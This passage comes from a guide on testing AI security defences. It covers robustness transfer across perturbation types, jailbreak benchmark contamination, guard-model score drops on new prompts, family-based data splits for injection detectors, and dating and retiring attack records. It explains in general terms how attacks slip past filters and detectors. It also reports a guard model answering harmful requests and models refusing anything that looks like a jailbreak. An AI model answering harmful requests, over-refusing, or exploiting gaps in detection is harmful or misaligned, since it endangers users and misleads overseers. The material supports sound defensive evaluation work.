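| Limit on the change per pixel in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score on the trained kind of change | Average score on six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The training helped against other kinds of change, up to a point. But as the researchers raised the limit from 4 to 16, the classifier got better at resisting the kind it was trained on and worse at resisting the rest. A developer who tested only with that kind would choose the model that was weaker against the other kinds.

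Adding a second kind of change to the training barely helped. The best model trained on one kind averaged 50.7 on the six others, and the best trained on two averaged 50.9, but training on both took twice as much computing power. Mixing random, non-malicious alterations into the training images raised another classifier's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its ordinary accuracy. The score is still low, but the improvement suggests that varied training data can help even when it contains no attacks.

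Testing only with small attacks can hide a model's weaknesses. One classifier appeared to resist slight warping, but its resistance disappeared when the warping was stronger. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), a study of 32 attacks, therefore recommends testing a wide range of attack types and sizes.

These experiments are old and used only image classifiers, so their numbers don't apply to language models. Still, they fit what Peng, Piet and their colleagues found later. Defences tend to work on attacks very similar to those their developers used, and much less reliably on attacks that work differently. Training the invoice agent on printed instructions gives the team some reason to expect it to resist new wordings, but hardly any to expect it to resist computed noise.

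### When the test becomes training data

A shared test set stops measuring security once it enters a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Suppose new attacks succeed against a model 20% of the time, but the model has learned to refuse 90% of the prompts in a public test. If the other 10% work as often as new attacks, the test will show a success rate of only 2%. This can happen without cheating, because developers may collect the prompts along with other web text, and members of the Frontier Model Forum may deliberately train on the jailbreaks they exchange.

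*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looks for signs of contamination in ten guard models that screen prompts. It compares their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

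The drop of 57 percentage points is much larger than the margin of error on the new prompts, which is about eight points. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could other differences between the two sets. Many of the new prompts posed as business or research requests, which may have been harder to recognise. The public set also seems to include several hundred harmless prompts, whereas 135 of the 145 new ones were attacks, so a guard that blocks too little would do better on the public set even if it had not been trained on it. To isolate contamination, a researcher would have to write new prompts that match the public set in style and proportion of attacks.

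Another guard, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 points. Young argues that developers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise, but a small drop doesn't by itself show that a guard works well, because one that catches half the attacks in both sets has no drop at all. Granite also sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them.

Keeping the test private is one precaution. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) withhold the attack prompts used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, partly so that developers can't train on them, but let authorised auditors and trusted researchers review the evidence. Most outsiders therefore have to take the results on trust. The prompts also become less secret each time a hosted model is tested, because the test sends them to the company that runs the model.

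Maple and colleagues tested eight models with openly available weights, using only known classes of attack. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain harmful requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks. Three of the models, however, gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. These models may have been robust, may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A developer can test for the last possibility by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak wording. If the model refuses those too, its low rate of unsafe responses is weak evidence of how it would handle a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording.

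A developer can also keep replacing the prompts. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), a proposal for renewable safety benchmarks, separates the harmful goal from the attack prompt that disguises it, so testers can keep the goals and write new prompts for each round. Keeping the same goals makes successive tests easier to compare if the new prompts are about as difficult as the old ones.

### Splitting by attack family

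Developers often divide a collection at random, using most of it for training and the rest for testing. With attack records, this usually makes the test too easy. Suppose a collection has 1,000 prompts, 50 from each of 20 templates. If the developer sets aside a random fifth for testing, every template will almost certainly appear in the training data, so the test will contain new prompts but no new attacks.

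Fomin measured a related effect with detectors that read a language model's internal activity. He combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, with about 105,000 samples. When he split the samples at random, one detector had an AUROC of 0.996, meaning it ranked a harmless prompt above an attack in 0.4% of comparisons. When he instead tested it on each dataset after training it on the other 17, the AUROC fell to 0.912 and the share of wrong rankings rose to 8.8%.

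With the random split, the detector could often give the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, because several datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text. A sample formatted like an office email, for instance, was probably harmless. A separate classifier could identify a sample's dataset 96.6% of the time. Some attack datasets were also much harder than the average suggests. On one, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the detector had not trained on it.

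A detector tested on a dataset left out of its training may still have trained on the same family of attacks from another dataset. If only the family is left out, the detector may still recognise the style of a source in its training data. The strictest test uses attacks whose family and source are both absent from that data.

Sorting attacks into families also takes judgement. Xu and colleagues distinguish seven families, including gradual conversations and variations on templates, and classify mixed methods by their dominant mechanism. When a test leaves one family out of training, it is safer to also leave out any mixed method that draws on that family. Translations and paraphrases of a prompt should stay in the same set as the original.

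The developer should report the result for each family, because an average can hide a weak result for one family. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test for prompt injection detectors, similarly separates results on familiar data from results on disguised or differently structured prompts. The developer should also test a detector's alarm threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that sets the threshold for a low false alarm rate and then checks whether it still works on a dataset left out of training. The paper also cites work in which several detectors in commercial use failed on instructions hidden in other material, the kind of attack the invoice team worries about most.

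### Dating and retiring records

The record of an attack should show when the attack was found and on which model version, when it became public, and when somebody last reproduced it, as well as when it was catalogued. The developer should add when her team first trained on the attack or used it to write a filter. With these dates, she can decide what the record is still useful for.

| What has happened | As evidence of security | Remaining use |
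|---|---|---|
| The team has trained on the attack or close variants | No longer counts | Check that later changes haven't undone the repair |
| The attack has become public | Weak unless newly written variants also fail | Detection, since more people can now copy it |
| The team has changed its model | Old result no longer counts; run the attack again | Choosing what to test first |
| Nobody can reproduce the attack on any current model | Counts for little | Background on the technique, and a test for older versions still in use |

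Developers can therefore retire a record from the security test without deleting it. Further training can make a model vulnerable to an old jailbreak again, and a filter for that jailbreak may take almost no resources to keep.

No fixed expiry date would suit every record. The fall in detection that Piet and colleagues measured gives a rough idea of how fast one kind of jailbreak changed in 2023, but attacks could change much faster when the attackers study a company's filters. A developer can measure the speed on her own product by running the existing detector each month on newly collected attacks, before adding any of them to its training data. If the detector misses more of them each month, she needs to retrain it more often or look for a family of attacks it doesn't cover.

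She should also give each edition of the test set a number. When she replaces old records, the success rate may change because the new attacks are harder or easier, even if the model hasn't changed. Running both editions once on the same version of the model shows how much of the difference comes from the test.
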